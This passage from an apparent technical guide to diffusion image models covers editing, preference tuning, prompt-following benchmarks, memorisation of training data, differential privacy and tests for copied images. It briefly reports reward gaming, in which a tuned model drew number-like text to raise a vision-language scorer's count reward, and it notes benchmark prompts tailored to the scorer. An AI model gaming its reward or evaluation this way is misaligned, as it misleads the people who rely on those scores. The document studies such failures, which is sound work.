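A simple way to edit a photograph is to add some noise to it, then denoise it with a new prompt. Adding more noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the photograph's layout. To edit only one area, the sampler can replace everything outside that area at every step with the same part of the original photograph, noised to match that step.

Other editors train the denoiser to take the original picture as an extra input. InstructPix2Pix (2022) gives the picture I and the written instruction T separate guidance scales:

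epsilon = epsilon(∅, ∅) + w_I · [ epsilon(I, ∅) − epsilon(∅, ∅) ] + w_T · [ epsilon(I, T) − epsilon(I, ∅) ]

Raising w_I keeps the result closer to the original, and raising w_T makes the edit stronger. Many current editors accept reference pictures, so they can often reproduce a subject without DreamBooth's extra training.

### Tuning a model to human preferences

Training on captioned pictures teaches a model what is common, including clumsy photographs. Preference tuning shifts it towards pictures people like. The data are usually pairs of pictures for the same prompt, with a record of which one a person preferred. A reward model r learns to score pictures so that

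P(A preferred to B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(B) − r(A) ) )

The builder then trains the diffusion model to raise the average reward, minus a penalty of beta times its divergence from the original model (this beta is unrelated to the noise schedule). The ideal result is another tilted distribution:

p*(x | c) ∝ p_original(x | c) · exp( r(x, c) / beta )

Reinforcement learning tackles this by trial and error. With a random sampler, each step is a draw from a known bell curve, so the computer can calculate its probability. DDPO, from Kevin Black and colleagues (2023), generates pictures, scores them and raises the probability of the steps that led to above-average scores. Flow-GRPO (2025) adds randomness to a flow model's sampler so that a similar method works.

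Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the equation for p* expresses the reward through the ratio p*/p_original, and putting that into the preference formula cancels the unknown constant. Since the exact probabilities are hard to compute, the diffusion version uses denoising errors instead. Let E₊ be the tuned network's squared noise error on the preferred picture minus the original network's error, and E₋ the same difference for the rejected picture. With a positive constant k, the loss is

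log( 1 + exp( k · (E₊ − E₋) ) )

Training therefore improves denoising of the preferred picture relative to the rejected one. The loss can also fall when both errors grow, if the error on the rejected picture grows faster, so the builder should separately track E₊, the error on the preferred picture.

A reward model is reliable only for pictures similar to those it was trained on. Suppose people prefer larger numbers up to about 4 and dislike anything beyond that, but the reward model was trained only on samples between 0 and 4 and learned r(x) = x. Tilting N(2, 1) by exp(x/beta) moves its mean to 2 + 1/beta. At beta = 1 the mean is 3, which is an improvement. At beta = 0.1 the mean is 12, which people would dislike even though the reward model scores it four times as high as 3.

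In pictures, over-optimisation often appears as one glossy style, similar faces and compositions, or details that raise the score without improving the picture. Black and colleagues rewarded a diffusion model for drawing a requested number of animals, using a vision-language model to score the pictures. The diffusion model learned to draw text resembling the number, which raised the score even when the number of animals was wrong. To detect over-optimisation, the builder can save checkpoints during tuning and compare the training reward with human choices, scores from a separate reward model, and the variety of pictures for one prompt. If the reward keeps rising while these get worse, an earlier checkpoint is better.

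### How well models followed prompts by late 2026

GenEval, long the standard test, uses an object detector to check whether images match 553 simple prompts about objects, counts, colours and positions. *Nucleus-Image* (2026) reports position scores of 0.85 for its own model, 0.76 for Alibaba's open model Qwen-Image and 0.22 for FLUX.1-dev. For counting, it reports 0.78 for its own model and 0.89 for Qwen-Image.

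GenEval no longer separates good models reliably. In *GenEval 2*, by Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), human judges rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image correct on 96.7% of rewritten prompts, but the automatic score was 82.1%. *EPIC* (2026) had a newer model recheck 41 pictures that GenEval had marked as counting errors, and it accepted 35 of them. Developers also tailor prompts to the scorer. For example, *Lens* (2026) rewrites GenEval's prompts with instructions to make the result easy for the test to verify, so its score isn't comparable with one from unaltered prompts.

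GenEval 2 combines 3 to 10 elements in each prompt, such as "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". Qwen-Image had the best result in human judgements, but it got only 35.8% of whole prompts right, compared with 85.3% of individual elements. Most of that drop comes from errors adding up across elements. If each element independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be entirely right. Counts, positions and actions between animals caused the most trouble. Without prompt rewriting, Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but placed them correctly only 60% of the time.

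Repeated attempts help considerably. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) adds a planner that can generate or edit a picture up to five times and choose the best result. With a Qwen generator, it scored 84.3 on GenEval 2's automatic measure, against 33.8 for Qwen-Image alone in the original study. That measure gives higher scores than human judges, who found 26.8% of the same Qwen-Image pictures entirely correct.

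Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, wrote 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every condition. The percentages of scored tasks passed were:

| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 with prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.3 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
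| FLUX.2 dev | 1.4 | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 40.8 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

GPT-6 Astra wrote a program to draw each picture, which gave more accurate but less attractive results. Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score but didn't help with spatial prompts. The improvement probably came from the language model working out the arithmetic and the facts beforehand. The test did not include FLUX 3 or OpenAI's Images 2.6.

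Negation is a separate weakness. In *NegT2IBench*, Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models on pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup", both of which require a cup to appear. FLUX.2-dev got 76.3% of single positive statements right and 42.6% of single negated ones. Across all the models, accuracy on colours fell from 85.0% to 31.3% when the statement was negated. The best model got only 8.4% right when a prompt combined two positive and two negated statements. Some correct results were luck, because a model that fails to process "non-red" may still happen to draw a blue cup.

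*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators on pairs of prompts, one with a negation and one without. Depending on the generator, the unwanted thing appeared clearly under both prompts in 8 to 19% of cases, and the negation only partly suppressed it in another 9 to 25%. Most other cases were too unclear to classify. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image responded to negation more than the open models did, but their average change was still only about 0.09 on a scale where 1 means complete suppression. Adding "no nudity" to a prompt is therefore an unreliable safeguard.

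## Training without copying the training data

A network with the lowest possible training loss would generate only its training examples, yet large image models mostly generate new pictures. Several things keep real networks from reaching this minimum, but they give some training pictures less protection against copying than others.

### Where the exact optimum goes wrong

Suppose the −1 and +1 of the two-number dataset are just two random draws from a standard bell curve. A good model should then return new numbers from the same curve. In a variance-preserving process, the best denoiser for the bell curve is alpha · x_t, but the one with the lowest training loss is still tanh(alpha x_t / sigma²). Given a noised sample of 0.5, they return:

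| alpha | sigma | Best for the bell curve | Lowest training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The two denoisers match under heavy noise, but under light noise the second jumps from almost −1 to almost +1 as x_t crosses zero. Its slope there is about 50, while the correct slope is 0.99. This jump sends every sample to a training example. A network that learns only a smooth version of the jump can still generate new numbers.

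Bonnaire and colleagues point out that the number of training examples needed to fill the gaps between examples grows exponentially with the number of values in each. Even a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale picture has 1,024 values, so no real dataset is large enough.

### Copying takes longer to learn

In the face experiments described earlier, Bonnaire and colleagues trained a U-Net with 4 million parameters on n celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset, varying n. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training face was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Good samples appeared after about 100,000 training steps regardless of n, while copies appeared after about 300n steps.

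With 1,024 faces, copying therefore starts at about 307,000 steps, three times as many as the network needs to produce good samples. With 32,768 faces, the same rule gives 9.8 million steps, or 98 times as many. The second figure is an extrapolation, because copies were counted only in runs of up to four million steps. But it is consistent with the measured training and held-out losses, which were still close together after 11 million steps. Below about 333 faces, copying would start before the samples became good, because 300n is less than 100,000.

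Repetition alone does not explain why larger datasets delay copying. It could have explained the delay in the runs that used 512 faces per step, because 300n steps always amount to about 154,000 passes through the data. But when Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole dataset at every step, so that all the networks had seen each example equally often, the larger datasets still delayed copying. They attribute this to neural networks learning smooth functions first. The exact optimum has steep jumps between examples at low noise, and these take longer to fit when there are more examples.

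Doubling the network's width halved both the training time needed to generate good faces and the time before copying began. If the dataset is large enough for a given network, the network can't represent all the jumps, and copying never starts. These experiments covered only networks of 1 to 16 million parameters.

The proportionality to n has held up better than the factor of 300. In *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026) trained a different U-Net on 1,024 faces, and the first copies appeared at 90,000 steps. With 4,096 faces and Adam, the optimiser that most builders use, 0.1% of samples were copies by step 20,000, whereas under the 300n rule copying would start at 1.2 million steps. A builder therefore cannot rely on a safe number of steps from someone else's experiment.

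### Networks that work on patches

A convolutional network estimates each pixel from a limited area around it. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, worked out the lowest training loss such a network can reach. The answer is again a weighted average of training examples, but with separate weights for each pixel p:

w_i(p) = exp( −|patch of x_t around p − alpha · patch of x_i around p|² / (2 sigma²) )

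When each pixel's estimate depends only on a small patch of the picture, different parts of the result can come from different training examples. Suppose the training set is two pictures of two pixels each, (−1, −1) and (+1, +1), and each patch is a single pixel. Each pixel then settles on −1 or +1 independently, so the sampler can also return (−1, +1) and (+1, −1). With 100 pixels, two such pictures would give 2^100 possible results. In real networks the patches overlap, which forces neighbouring areas to fit together.

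Convolutional networks also apply the same filters everywhere, a property called translational equivariance. By itself, this would only let the network produce shifted copies of training pictures. Combined with the limited area, it lets a patch from one position in a training picture appear at any position in a new one.

Kamb and Ganguli used these formulas to compute pictures without training a network, then compared them with the output of trained convolutional networks given the same starting noise. They fitted only one setting, the patch size at each noise level. The median r², where 1 means perfect agreement, was between 0.94 and 0.96 on four small-image datasets. The theory also explains extra limbs, which appear when the patches are too small late in sampling to show how many limbs the picture already has.

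For U-Nets with attention layers, the median r² on CIFAR-10 fell to about 0.77. Attention connects distant parts of the picture and seems to assemble patches into coherent objects. The theory therefore explains less about current transformers, which use attention in every layer. The theory also suggests that a new picture can contain recognisable fragments of training pictures, which a search for whole-picture copies could miss.

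### Different training sets, the same denoiser

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested how much data is enough in practice. They trained pairs of U-Nets on separate sets of CelebA faces, after removing duplicates, and then gave both networks in each pair the same starting noise.

With 1 to 100 faces per set, each network returned near-copies of its own training faces. With 1,000, the results resembled a training face but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated almost the same face, which didn't resemble any picture in either training set. Their denoising errors on training and test pictures also matched at every noise level. Since the two sets shared no pictures, the networks must have learned something that did not depend on the particular examples.

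The networks could agree after training on so little data because they shared a strong bias toward certain solutions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that the denoisers break a picture into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth areas, then shrink the patterns that are mostly noise. This works well for photographs. On artificial images that needed different patterns, the networks still used the wave-like ones and denoised less well. So although agreement between two networks is good evidence against copying, they may share the same errors.

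### Why some pictures are still copied

The face experiments used no captions and, in Kadkhodaie and colleagues' case, no duplicates. Web collections have both, and each makes copying more likely.

If a picture appears 100 times in a dataset, training draws it 100 times as often as a picture that appears once, and it has 100 times the weight in the exact optimum. Duplicates are common on the web because many sites use the same product photographs, film posters and stock images. Ryan Webster and colleagues estimated in 2023 that about 30% of the images in LAION-2B, the English-language part of LAION-5B, were duplicates.

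Captions can single out one picture even if it appears only once in the training data. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models* that copying was common in models trained with captions but often absent in models trained without them. If only one training picture has a given caption, the exact optimum for that caption is an average over that picture alone. In the two-number dataset, if only +1 has a given label, the best estimate for that label is +1 at every noise level, including pure noise.

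Guidance then strengthens the effect, as Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, showed mathematically. Suppose the network has learned one caption and its picture x* almost perfectly. At the first sampling step, the estimate with the prompt is already close to x*, while the estimate without it is close to mu, the average of all the training data. With guidance scale w, the combined estimate is approximately

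mu + w · (x* − mu)

so guidance multiplies everything that distinguishes the picture from the average. With mu = 0, x* = 1 and w = 7.5, the guided estimate is 7.5. The next noised sample therefore contains a strong trace of the picture, and the network receives that sample in both of its evaluations, so even the estimate without the prompt can begin to move towards x*. The proof assumes ideal denoisers, but it helps to explain how some prompts return the same picture from any starting noise.

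Another weakness of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is how it pads short prompts. Its text encoder always outputs 77 vectors, and the program fills the unused places by repeating the end-of-text marker. The encoder's training optimises only the vector at the end marker, which summarises the whole caption, so the repeated markers produce many near-copies of that summary. According to *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (Kim and No, 2026), every previously reported prompt that triggers copies is shorter than 40 tokens, which leaves room for more than 30 repetitions.

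Kim and No tested 458 such prompts by blanking out some of the vectors and comparing the new picture with the one the prompt normally gave. They measured similarity with SSCD, a score from a network trained to detect copied images, where values above 0.5 usually indicate a copy. Blanking the end marker itself barely changed the picture (similarity 0.95). Blanking the words of the prompt lowered the similarity to 0.42, and blanking the padding lowered it to 0.07.

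Stable Diffusion 2.1 copies far less, which many researchers have attributed to the removal of duplicates from its training data. Kim and No mainly credit a change of text encoder that happened to replace the repeated marker with neutral padding. Their experiment shows that version 1.4 needs the repeated marker to reproduce these pictures, but not how much either change contributed to the improvement in version 2.1. Measuring that would require training models that differ in only one of the two changes. Neutral padding has no downside, so it is worth using with this kind of encoder anyway.

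### Typical or unusual pictures?

Many researchers expected unusual examples to be the most at risk of being copied. Once a network has learned the general pattern, the examples that don't fit it account for most of the remaining loss, so further training concentrates on them. Studies of image classifiers support this view.

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, found the same in diffusion models. In their theory, copying around a given point depends on the expected number of training examples nearby. If there are 50,000 examples and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling nearby, the expected number is 50, and the model can blend them. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected number is 0.005, and any example that does fall there has no others nearby to blend with. In experiments on CIFAR-10, models copied isolated pictures more than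 those with close neighbours. They copied cars and trucks more than ships and aeroplanes, which often share a plain blue background. On CelebA, they copied portraits with hats more than those without.

Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, reached the opposite conclusion. They generated strings of symbols from nested rules, using some rules more often than others, so they knew exactly how typical each string was. They trained diffusion models on 20,000 distinct strings out of 6.4 billion possible ones. The models first copied the strings built from common parts. The same happened with 10,000 CelebA faces, where the researchers estimated how typical each face was from 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness or lipstick. Because every string was unique, removing duplicates would not have prevented the copying.

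The two results may be compatible because the groups measured different things. Merger and Goldt looked at the generated pictures closest to each training picture and calculated what share were copies. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when the first copy of each training example appeared. Suppose a model generates 100,000 pictures. Two are closest to an unusual training picture, and one of these is a copy, a rate of 50%. Another 500 are closest to a typical training picture, and five of these are copies, a rate of 1%. The unusual picture has the higher rate, but the typical one has more copies, so its first copy is likely to appear sooner. Neither group tested this explanation.

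The copy test may also favour Merger and Goldt's result. Both groups compared a generated face's distances to the nearest and second-nearest training faces. A generated face near an isolated training face is more easily counted as a copy, because the second-nearest training face is far away. For now, builders should not assume that either typical or unusual pictures are safe from copying.

### Removing duplicates and varying captions

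The first step is to remove duplicates, including resized, cropped and recoloured versions. A program turns each picture into a list of features, finds pairs whose features are very similar, and keeps one picture from each group. Comparing every pair among 600 million pictures would take 1.8 × 10¹⁷ comparisons, so when OpenAI prepared the data for DALL-E 2 in 2022, it sorted the pictures into clusters and compared only those in the same cluster. In a test on part of the data, using one clustering found 85% of the duplicate pairs, and combining the results from five different clusterings found 97%.

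OpenAI removed about a quarter of its dataset. It then gave the retrained model 50,000 captions from the training data and found no copies. People slightly preferred the new model's pictures. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reported a smaller benefit on CIFAR-10. After removing 5,275 of the 50,000 pictures, they could recover 986 training pictures instead of 1,280, a 23% reduction.

The builder should remove duplicates before setting aside held-out examples. Otherwise, versions of the same picture can end up in both sets, and the held-out loss will be low even when the network is memorising. The main choice is the similarity threshold. A loose one catches more altered copies but also removes different photographs of the same subject.

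The next step is to make captions less specific, or to give each picture several captions and draw one at random in each training step. In *Mitigate Replication and Copying in Diffusion Models* (2023), broader captions lowered a replication score, which measures how closely generated pictures resemble training pictures, from 0.662 to 0.449. FID barely changed, from 17.39 to 17.41, but FID does not measure whether a model trained on vague captions follows detailed prompts less well.

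The same work also mixed other material into the training pictures and their captions. With both mixing weights at 0.1, the replication score was 0.417 and FID was 15.7. Raising both weights to 0.5 lowered the replication score to 0.257 but raised FID to 62.0, which means the pictures were much worse.

### Choosing the model's size and when to stop

A smaller network starts copying its training images later in training. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues saw this on CelebA with networks of 63 and 109 million parameters, but the smaller one spent longer in an intermediate phase in which it generated too many faces with common features. In Bonnaire and colleagues' experiments, a narrower network also took proportionally longer to produce good samples, so shrinking it didn't widen the safe window. Adding different images to the training set does widen it. If no more images are available, a builder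 can try several network sizes and keep the smallest that gives acceptable quality.

The usual rule is to stop training when the held-out loss at low noise levels is lowest, which requires saving the network often. This takes little extra work and prevented nearly all outright copying in the face experiments, but it doesn't remove every trace of the training data.

Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on sets of 1,024 CelebA faces and compared the faces that pairs of networks generated from the same noise. As training went on, these faces first became more alike, then began to differ well before the held-out loss reached its minimum. By that minimum, some resembled faces in their own network's training set, though fewer than 0.1% counted as copies. The researchers suggest that networks first learn coarse features,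 which they would learn from any large sample of faces, and later learn fine detail that depends more on the particular examples. The held-out loss can keep falling during this later phase.

Verma and colleagues found traces of individual training pictures in networks that had not yet produced copies. In a network trained on 1,024 faces, held-out loss was lowest at 45,000 steps. By 65,000 steps, the score had begun to pull samples inwards more strongly around training faces than around held-out faces. The first copy appeared 25,000 steps later. In another run, only 0.1% of ordinary samples were copies, but after 500 rounds of adding a little noise and removing it, more than 30% were.

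If the data are sensitive, the builder can train two networks on separate halves and stop when their outputs agree most. This doubles the training compute, halves the data available to each network, and gives up some of the later improvement in held-out loss. It also doesn't guarantee that any particular picture is safe from copying.

A finished model learns a single picture in a similar order. In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) froze Stable Diffusion 2.1 and trained only a few vectors that steer it, using one picture at a time. The general subject appeared within about 100 steps, while the exact appearance took a median of 21 times as long. With eight vectors, the model reproduced the training picture by step 2,500. With only one, it learned the subject but didn't reproduce the picture exactly in the time allowed. Using few vectors and stopping early should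 therefore make it easier to add a subject without storing the photograph.

### Differentially private training

None of these measures limits what the model can reveal about a particular person. Differential privacy does. It requires that adding or removing one training example should barely change the probability of any result:

P(result with the example) ≤ e^ε · P(result without it) + δ

Here ε sets the strength of the guarantee (unrelated to the noise epsilon), and δ is a small allowance, usually less than 1 divided by the number of examples. Suppose a model trained without a certain scan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of generating something that matches it. If ε is 1, adding the scan to the training data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in 1,000, plus δ. If ε is 10, the limit is above 100%, so the formula gives no useful limit in this case, although training this way may still reduce copying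 in practice.

The standard method changes the training step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, the change each weight needs, separately for every example.
2. Shrink any gradient whose length exceeds a fixed limit, so that no example has a large influence.
3. Add up the gradients and add Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit.
4. Update the weights, and keep a running total of the privacy used so far.

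Computing separate gradients takes more memory and time, and the added noise harms quality. Tim Dockhorn and colleagues trained private diffusion models on handwritten digits in 2022, and FID worsened from 5.0 at ε = 10 to 23.4 at ε = 1. When Carlini and colleagues tried the method on CIFAR-10, training failed to converge.

Private training works much better when it starts from a model trained on public pictures, because it then only has to adapt that model. In 2023, Sahra Ghalebikesabi and colleagues used this approach to lower the best FID for private CIFAR-10 models from 26.2 to 9.8. However, the privacy guarantee covers only the private pictures, and the public ones may show people who never agreed to the pictures being used.

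### Medical images

Medical images combine several of these risks, because hospitals often have only hundreds or thousands of scans of a given kind and every scan belongs to a patient. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Salman Ul Hassan Dar and colleagues trained latent diffusion models on CT, MRI and X-ray datasets. On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training images, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies of patient data. Larger datasets, smaller networks and randomly altered training images reduced copying, and longer training increased it.

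By the 300n rule, a model trained on 200 scans would start copying at 60,000 steps, before it produced good samples. The exact numbers would differ for scans, but with so few, there may be no point in training when the model produces good samples without copying. In that case, starting from a model trained on other images, or pooling data between hospitals, is more promising than changing when training stops.

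Several steps also need to change for medical data:

- Neighbouring slices of a CT scan are nearly identical, so 300 slices from one patient act much like 300 duplicates. The builder can keep a few slices per patient or train on whole volumes.
- All of a patient's images should go into either the training set or the held-out set. Otherwise, the held-out loss can hide memorisation.
- A full radiology report is an extremely specific caption and may match only one patient. Broad labels, such as the body part and the diagnosis, are safer.
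- The privacy guarantee should cover patients, not images. If ε is 1 per image and a patient has ten images, the guarantee for that patient is only ε = 10.

An unusual implant or deformity, or a face reconstructed from a head scan, can identify a patient even after names are removed from the files.

Private training can still produce useful medical images. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues applied their method to microscope pictures of lymph-node tissue from Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset. A classifier trained only on the generated pictures detected tumours with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 96.5% for the best classifier trained on real ones. That loss may well be acceptable for teaching students or testing software, but in training a diagnostic tool it could mean many missed tumours.

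## Testing a finished model for copied training data

Careful training reduces copying, but the builder still has to search the finished model's output to find out how much remains. This requires a definition of a copy and a way to tell copies from chance resemblances.

### What counts as a copy

Generated pictures almost never match a training picture in every pixel, because the sampler and the latent decoder both introduce small errors. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, a study that Nicholas Carlini also worked on, therefore used a distance. For pictures a and b, each a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, it is

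distance = √( [ (a_1 − b_1)² + … + (a_d − b_d)² ] / d )

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" counts a training picture as extracted if a procedure that doesn't use the picture itself can make the model generate something within a distance of 0.15 from it. That distance is a typical difference of 38 brightness levels out of 255, whereas saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02, or 5 levels. The definition is deliberately narrow. Stable Diffusion can draw a recognisable Barack Obama, but the nearest training pictures are more than 0.3 away, so the portrait doesn't count as a copy, although it could still harm someone's privacy.

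A fixed distance cutoff doesn't reliably identify copies among the small pictures of CIFAR-10, where two different blue skies can be within 0.05 of each other. Nasr and colleagues instead divided a generated picture's distance to the nearest training picture by half its average distance to the 50 nearest. If the nearest is at 0.07 and the 50 average 0.2, the result is 0.7, which suggests a copy. A generated blue sky with distances of 0.06 and 0.07 gets 1.7, too high to suggest a copy.

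Cropping or shifting a picture changes most of its pixels, so detecting near copies requires comparing features rather than pixels. The usual measure is SSCD, the copy-detection score from the previous section, which is the cosine of the angle between the two pictures' lists of features. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) compared ten feature extractors in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery*. On photographs with an object or background pasted in from another, SSCD scored 67 out of 100 for ranking the true source first, while CLIP, which mainly captures subject matter, scored 20.

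A single similarity score for the whole picture can miss a collage. If a generated picture takes a car from one photograph and a tree from another, it can't be very close to both unless the two photographs resemble each other. Somepalli and colleagues therefore also split the features into chunks, compared each chunk separately and kept the best match.

*A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (Webster, 2023) described template copies, which reproduce a training picture except in certain fixed areas. Many come from online shops that photograph one room and then change only the carpet.

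| Kind of copy | What matches | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nearly every pixel | Pixel distance |
| Near | The same picture, perhaps cropped or recoloured | SSCD |
| Template | The layout, apart from fixed areas that vary | Search the whole training set, then mask those areas |
| Partial | One object or background | Compare parts of the pictures |

### The extraction experiments

Nasr and colleagues searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for copied training pictures, starting with the 350,000 that had the most duplicates, since these were the most likely to be copied. They used the captions as prompts and generated 500 pictures for each, 175 million in all. Different starting noise should normally give different pictures, so they flagged a prompt if at least 10 of its 500 pictures were nearly identical. To avoid matching pictures that shared only a plain background, they cut each picture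 into 16 tiles and judged similarity by the pair of tiles that differed most.

The researchers confirmed 94 extractions by checking the flagged pictures against the training set, and raised the total to 109 by judging by eye. The 94 are about one for every 3,700 prompts, even though the researchers chose prompts likely to cause copying. Of the extracted pictures, 58% showed a recognisable person and 35% came with an explicit copyright notice restricting their use.

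Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied more. The same method extracted 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. It also extracted 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures. Each of those 3 appeared only once, so removing duplicates would not have protected them. A search for copies of 10,000 unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion found none.

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so a full search was possible. Nasr and colleagues trained 16 models, each on a random half of the dataset, and generated 65,536 pictures with each, or about a million in total. Across all 16 models, they recovered 1,280 different training pictures, about 2.5% of the dataset, so this figure is not the rate for a single model.

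An attacker can find out that a picture was used to train a model even if the model never generates it, and a search for copies doesn't measure this risk. In this attack, called membership inference, the attacker checks whether the denoiser's error on the picture is unusually low. Nasr and colleagues compared a model's errors with those of other models trained on known halves of CIFAR-10, and identified 71% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

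Somepalli and colleagues generated pictures from 9,000 random captions in Stable Diffusion's training data, rather than from the most duplicated ones, and searched 12 million training pictures for matches. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had an SSCD score above 0.5. This rate is much higher than one in 3,700, probably because it includes copied objects and backgrounds. It is probably also an underestimate, since the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data. No generated picture matched the training picture its caption came from, so comparing only those pairs would have missed every match.

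Webster found a search that takes much less computation. The denoiser's first estimate from pure noise is normally blurry, but it is already sharp when the prompt triggers a copy. Webster measured how much a single evaluation changed the noise for each of 2 million captions, then examined those with the largest changes. For models that only return pictures, Webster looked for edges that appeared in the same places across four different noise draws. By Webster's estimate, this takes 2,000 times less computation than generating 500 full pictures per prompt.

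| Model | Exact copies of the caption's own picture | Exact copies of another picture | Template copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | 71 | 37 | 45 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| DeepFloyd IF | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| Midjourney v4 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| OpenJourney | 73 | 14 | 29 |
| RealisticVision | 90 | 15 | 32 |

Webster reports no exact copies from Stable Diffusion 2 in the text but lists four in the table of results. Webster tested the last four models only with prompts already found using Stable Diffusion, so these models may copy other pictures too. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 and DeepFloyd IF had removed duplicates from the training data, which seems to have reduced exact copies more than template copies. A duplicate filter can, for example, keep every picture of one room shown with 60 different carpets. OpenJourney and RealisticVision are fine-tuned versions of Stable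 Diffusion 1, and they still copy training pictures.

Fine-tuning can also make a model copy the pictures used to fine-tune it. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) considers an attacker who downloads both a fine-tuned model and the original it came from, and tries to recover those pictures. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model should test it against the fine-tuning pictures as well.

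An attacker doesn't necessarily need captions to extract training images. In *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, Sharma and Martiniani (2026) repeatedly added noise to a picture and removed it with Stable Diffusion 1.4, without a prompt. In one run of 10,000 rounds, the picture turned into a room with a yellow chair and stayed that way for more than 2,000 rounds. A reverse image search found the same room on shopping sites, with different artwork on the wall. Blocking known captions therefore can't stop someone who controls the sampler.

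### Why a high score is not yet evidence

Unrelated pictures can also be similar. When Somepalli and colleagues tested a latent diffusion model trained on ImageNet, bananas and theatre curtains had some of the highest similarity scores because pictures of them don't vary much, but none of the pictures was a copy.

*The Null Is the Hard Part* (Majhi and Bagchi, 2026) argues that a copying score needs a null distribution, the range of scores to expect if the model has copied nothing. It provides one test for a whole model and another for individual pictures.

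For the whole-model test, the builder needs held-out pictures drawn at random from the same collection as the training pictures:

1. Take equal numbers of training and held-out pictures, and generate some samples.
2. Count the samples that are very close to a training picture, and subtract the number very close to a held-out picture. "Very close" means within a quarter of the typical distance between a real picture and its nearest neighbour.
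3. Mix the real pictures together, relabel them at random as "training" or "held-out", and repeat the calculation. Do this 199 times.
4. If b of the 199 random labellings give a difference at least as large as the true one, the p-value is (1 + b)/200.

If the model copied nothing, the true training and held-out labels should give results similar to those from random labels. Suppose 20 samples are close to training pictures and 3 are close to held-out pictures, a difference of 17. If only 1% of random labellings give a difference of 17 or more, the p-value is 0.01, which is strong evidence of copying.

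The test needs enough real pictures to detect copying. Suppose the training set is −1 and +1, the held-out numbers are −0.3 and 0.6, and the model returns only −1 and +1. There are six ways to label two of the four numbers as training data, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/6, even though the model only copies.

Majhi and Bagchi trained small networks on parts of CIFAR-10, for 100,000 steps except where noted, and generated 500 samples from each:

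| Training pictures | Copies among 500 samples | Different pictures copied | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 483 | 96 | 0.005 |
| 200 | 401 | 128 | 0.005 |
| 500 | 103 | 74 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.13 |
| 1,000, trained for 300,000 steps | 24 | 21 | 0.055 |
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 |

The p-values come from a refined version of the count, which combines all thresholds up to the cut-off. The two copies at 1,000 pictures were too few for the test to detect, so a high p-value doesn't prove that a model never copies.

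The zero for 50,000 pictures is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Majhi and Bagchi compared the samples with only 2,000 of the training pictures. If 5% of the 500 samples had been copies of pictures spread evenly over the training set, only one on average would have matched a picture in that subset.

Even if a complete comparison finds no copies among n independent samples, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For 500 samples, that is 0.6%, or 6,000 copies per million pictures. OpenAI found no copies when it tested DALL-E 2 with 50,000 captions, which puts the limit at 0.006% for captions of that kind.

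The result also depends on what the test counts. Majhi and Bagchi tested 24 generators that copied almost nothing. Counting how many samples had a training picture as their nearest neighbour gave a positive result for 7 of them. This can happen when samples lie slightly closer to the training set on average, even if none copies a picture. Counting only very close matches gave no positive results, and the refined version gave one, about as many as chance would produce at a 5% level. The stricter counts were also more sensitive to real copying. They detected 10 copies planted among 500 samples every time, whereas the nearest-neighbour count needed about 50.

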